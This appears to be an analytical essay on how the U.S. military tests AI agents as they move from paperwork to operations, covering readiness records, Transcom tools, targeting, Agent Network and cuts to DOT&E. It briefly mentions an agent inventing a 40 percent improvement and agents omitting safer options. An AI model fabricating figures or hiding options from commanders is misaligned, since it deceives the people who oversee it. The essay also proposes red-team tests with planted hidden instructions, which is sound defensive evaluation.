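It is unclear whether Davis's tools use an LLM, and merging tables does not require one. Suppose a similar battalion adds an agent that reads medical forms and updates readiness records. Specialist Reyes, a fictional soldier, has injured a knee. One form bars Reyes from deploying until 3 March, and a later form extends that to 3 June, but the agent finds only the earlier one.

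1. On 4 March the agent marks Reyes as fit to deploy.
2. Reyes is the only trained receiver operator on a team of five, and the software now counts the team as ready.
3. The brigade's screen shows ten ready teams out of ten, without names or medical forms.
4. That night the division gives the battalion a mission that needs all ten.
5. At the airfield, a medic opens Reyes's file and stops Reyes from boarding. The team has to leave without its operator or stay behind.

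The brigade has a few hours to find another operator, whereas a clerk would have had weeks to correct the wrong date if it had affected only a training roster.

Combining records also makes a report more likely to contain an error. A team of five with one vehicle and one radio depends on seven entries, so a brigade report on ten teams depends on 70. If each entry independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, which sounds good for a single form, about half of the brigade's reports would still contain at least one wrong entry. Many of these errors would be harmless, for example because the team was already short of a driver.

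The opposite error, in which the agent marks a fit soldier as injured, is harder to notice because the team stays at home and no medic checks the file.

### Five differences between paperwork and operations

U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for all the U.S. forces, used AI much closer to operations during the war with Iran. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that data scientists placed on the command's operations floor built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, with a first version of each due within 24 hours. One tool summarised State Department cables that might affect the command, such as those on overflight restrictions. A bot also summarised the previous day's movements for the commander, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer,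 said this had taken four or five people hours.

Both jobs resemble office work, because the software reads a pile of documents and produces a page. The number of late aircraft is easy to check, but it is harder to notice that the summary omits a cable. If it left out a country's refusal to allow overflights, planners might find out only after they had loaded the aircraft. Samuelson gave no error rate for either tool.

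| | Medal eligibility | Moving cargo | Planning a campaign | Intelligence for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone know the right answer? | Yes, from the records | Mostly, within days | Rarely, even afterwards | Sometimes, but perhaps too late |
| How soon must someone find an error? | Within months | Within hours or days | Before forces move | Before the strike |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | Yes, but the delay remains | Only in part | No |
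| Is an enemy trying to cause it? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is harmed? | A soldier's career | Troops waiting for supplies | Troops and civilians | Often civilians |

Planning is the hardest of these to test, because nobody can find out how rejected plans would have turned out. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams using agents analysed a mission 36 percent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. The claim appears alongside promotion for an e-book from Scale AI, which sells AI to the armed forces, and the research organisation that ran the test is unnamed. Even if the figure is right, the test shows that graders liked the analysis, not that a plan would work against an enemy who reacts to it.

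An enemy can also make an agent fail more often than it did in testing. A test on 300 random cases shows how often an agent fails on similar cases. But if it fails on one unusual paint scheme in a thousand, an opponent who discovers the scheme can paint every truck that way. Network defence has a similar problem because agents have to read files and logs that attackers may have written. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents. A good record with leave requests would be little evidence of how well such a team would cope with hidden instructions.

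Outdated records can do irreversible harm. On the first day of the war, US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that the site had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. Sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been the cause, and Just Security describes reports that a preliminary military inquiry reached the same conclusion. According to an LA Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database.

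People disagree about what part AI played in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The Decoder cites earlier reports that an LLM inside Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the people who compiled the target lists, and Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Opinio Juris objects to the question because AI is one part of a larger system for choosing targets. The Defense Department had not issued an official statement by mid-July.

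For anyone building an agent, the 2019 note matters more than who was to blame. An agent might have found the note if it could search the analyst's tool, but with access only to the official database, it would have repeated the error faster than a person.

### Which evidence carries over

Some of what an office learns from paperwork is useful in operations. Logs of every record an agent opens and permissions that the surrounding software enforces will be just as valuable in an operations center. Security controls carry over if the agent stays on the same platform, although GenAI.mil's IL5 authorization does not cover secret information. Staff also keep their skill at checking an agent's work. A captain who has caught an agent inventing a 40 percent improvement will probably ask for the source of a claim about an enemy brigade.

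Accuracy on forms is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Cody Nichols, a hobbyist who runs dozens of agents on home computers, wants the armed forces to put agents under human commanders. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) cites published results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. If skill is that uneven, good results on a hundred kinds of form don't show that an agent can read a ship's cargo list. Nichols would qualify agents for each task separately, on real missions, and make the commander responsible for the risk.

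Reviewers' catch rates for paperwork do not apply to operations either, because operations leave less time to check. By the formula used for the colonel's award packets, a reviewer who catches 86 percent of mistakes with ten minutes per packet would catch under 10 percent with 30 seconds. Mistakes in an intelligence summary may also be harder to find, because the reviewer can't confirm the details with the enemy forces it describes.

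In officials' experience, military AI has not advanced simply from safe office work to risky operations. At a panel on 5 November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem". But automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", according to *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026). Damchik said AI could speed up research and queries, but called analysis partly an art.

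This makes sense if the main obstacle is knowing the right answer. Someone can label thousands of photographs of tanks and count how many the software recognises, but two good analysts may read the same troop movement differently. However, a task that is easy to test can still be dangerous to get wrong. If the software wrongly identifies something as a tank, the error may lead to a strike.

Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, told the same panel that AI was most useful for taking people off low-value work, and named human resources and logistics. He attributed the overpromising to people who expect AI to replace staff rather than assist them. Neither official gave error rates.

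### Does paperwork teach the right habits?

The case for learning on paperwork is strong, because an office agent produces thousands of results that can be checked against known answers, and most of its mistakes lead to lost hours rather than deaths. Staff who do not learn there may have to learn during a war, with a day to produce a working tool, as at Transportation Command. A ban on office experiments would have left the command under the same pressure, with fewer people who knew how agents fail.

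Strict controls on small tools could also stop people from learning. Speaking about VECTOR, the soldier-built promotion tool, Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council told DefenseScoop that the armed forces need enough guardrails to work safely "but no more", because long development times deter builders. He still wanted such tools to go through validation tests.

The opposing argument is that office work can teach people to approve too quickly. A colonel who signs 300 award packets a month, at two minutes each, and rarely hears of a mistake will reasonably conclude that two minutes is enough. The same officer may later run an operations center, where an agent's proposals look just as polished. Senior leaders can also draw the wrong lesson, because they see large numbers of users and hours saved but few error rates, which gives them reason to ask for agents in operations too.

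The analyst Carlton Haelig thought the VECTOR episode was fairly minor but saw a general risk in it. He told DefenseScoop that in the rush to adopt AI, new tools do not get the review they otherwise would, and that this matters more in combat.

Whether people learn caution from paperwork probably depends on whether they hear about their mistakes. If an office plants errors in the queue of a colonel who reviews 300 packets a month and reports the results, the colonel will learn caution. Otherwise, the colonel may never learn that ten of the packets were wrong. Paperwork is good training only in offices that measure errors, and few have published any sign that they do.

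The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy started projects for office agents and battle-management agents at the same time. Staff got Agent Designer in March, and the battle-management project followed in June.

### Agent Network

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes Agent Network as a project to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning through execution". The department's AI office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company whose software coordinates AI systems.

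Agents in the Department of War's Agent Network continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

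This limit is important because it rules out the worst kind of mistake, in which software fires by itself. But an agent that presents four options has left out the others, much as the Army's screening software keeps some sergeants' files from the board. A commander can reject all four options, but may not know that the agent left out a safer fifth, or a report that the building next door is a clinic.

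The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout. It has not published results, a pass mark or the name of the organisation doing the tests. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of an agent's failures would be useful to an enemy. The department could still reveal who tests the network and whether the testers can stop its release. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) notes that in April, before the launch, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the AI office, praised a team that evaluates the safety and reliability of AI workflows. He was speaking about the department's AI in general.

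The test methods are also unfinished. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI systems under realistic conditions, but excludes generative AI until the procedures for it "mature". *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's office for testing during development, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

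Outside opinion on the project is divided. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that an LLM does limited computation for each word or part of a word, so it cannot reliably solve problems that need more. The argument is weaker for agents, which can write out more steps or hand a calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but worries about a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

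A defence intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge. Identifying the person responsible may also be hard. The strategy gives each flagship project a single accountable leader, but in November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who directs Maven, which Agent Network builds on. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post and that several other senior roles were empty.

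### The operational test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, checks whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions before troops depend on them. It would be an obvious choice to examine an agent that advises commanders. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, projecting savings of $300 million a year.

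By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber program had regained nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare group had five of its former 19.

The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts, since some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. But staff told GAO that they each had more programs to oversee, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Defense News points out that GAO identified a risk, not a faulty system that had already reached troops.

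Hegseth defends faster buying by saying "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Waiting years for a useful system also endangers troops, and the old office could slow a program down. But when software changes every few months, a shortage of testers may leave most versions without independent testing.

The public has also lost a source of evidence. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. DOT&E's work matters to offices as well as weapons programs. For example, it reported thousands of open help-desk tickets affecting soldiers' pay in IPPS-A.

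### Moving an agent up one level

Suppose the battalion's agent shows who is fit to deploy, and the brigade wants it to also recommend which teams to send. The brigade could require the agent to meet the following conditions in order, and stop at the first one it fails.

1. **The agent has a good record in its present job.** A year of randomly checked entries shows that it has stayed within the limits in its assurance case.
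2. **Someone writes a new claim for the new decision.** The old claim was about correct entries. The new one might be that fewer than one recommendation in 100 includes a team that can't go. A named post owns the claim.
3. **Independent testers use new cases.** The 2024 manual requires test data that the developers have never seen and that resemble real operations. The evidence is an error rate for each kind of unit. If experienced officers cannot agree on the right answers, the agent may look up facts but should not recommend.
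4. **A hostile team tries to make it fail.** The team plants forged forms, outdated records and hidden instructions. The evidence is the worst result it achieved and whether anybody noticed.
5. **Reviewers find planted errors at operational speed.** The brigade measures their catch rate at two in the morning during an alert, with the time they would really have.
6. **The agent runs beside the staff in exercises.** Its recommendations affect no orders. Afterwards, officers examine every disagreement and record who was right.
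7. **A person checks the decisive fact before any action that nobody can undo.** That person uses a source the agent did not use, and the log records the date of that source. For a target, this might be a recent photograph of the building.
8. **Someone outside the project can refuse.** That official has enough staff to examine the evidence. Approval ends when the model, its sources or its permissions change.

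The 82nd could do much of this with little effort. Every practice alert shows which soldiers turn up fit and which vehicles start, so a battalion of 400 could check 400 entries in one night. An alert could not show whether an agent gives good advice about where to send the battalion.
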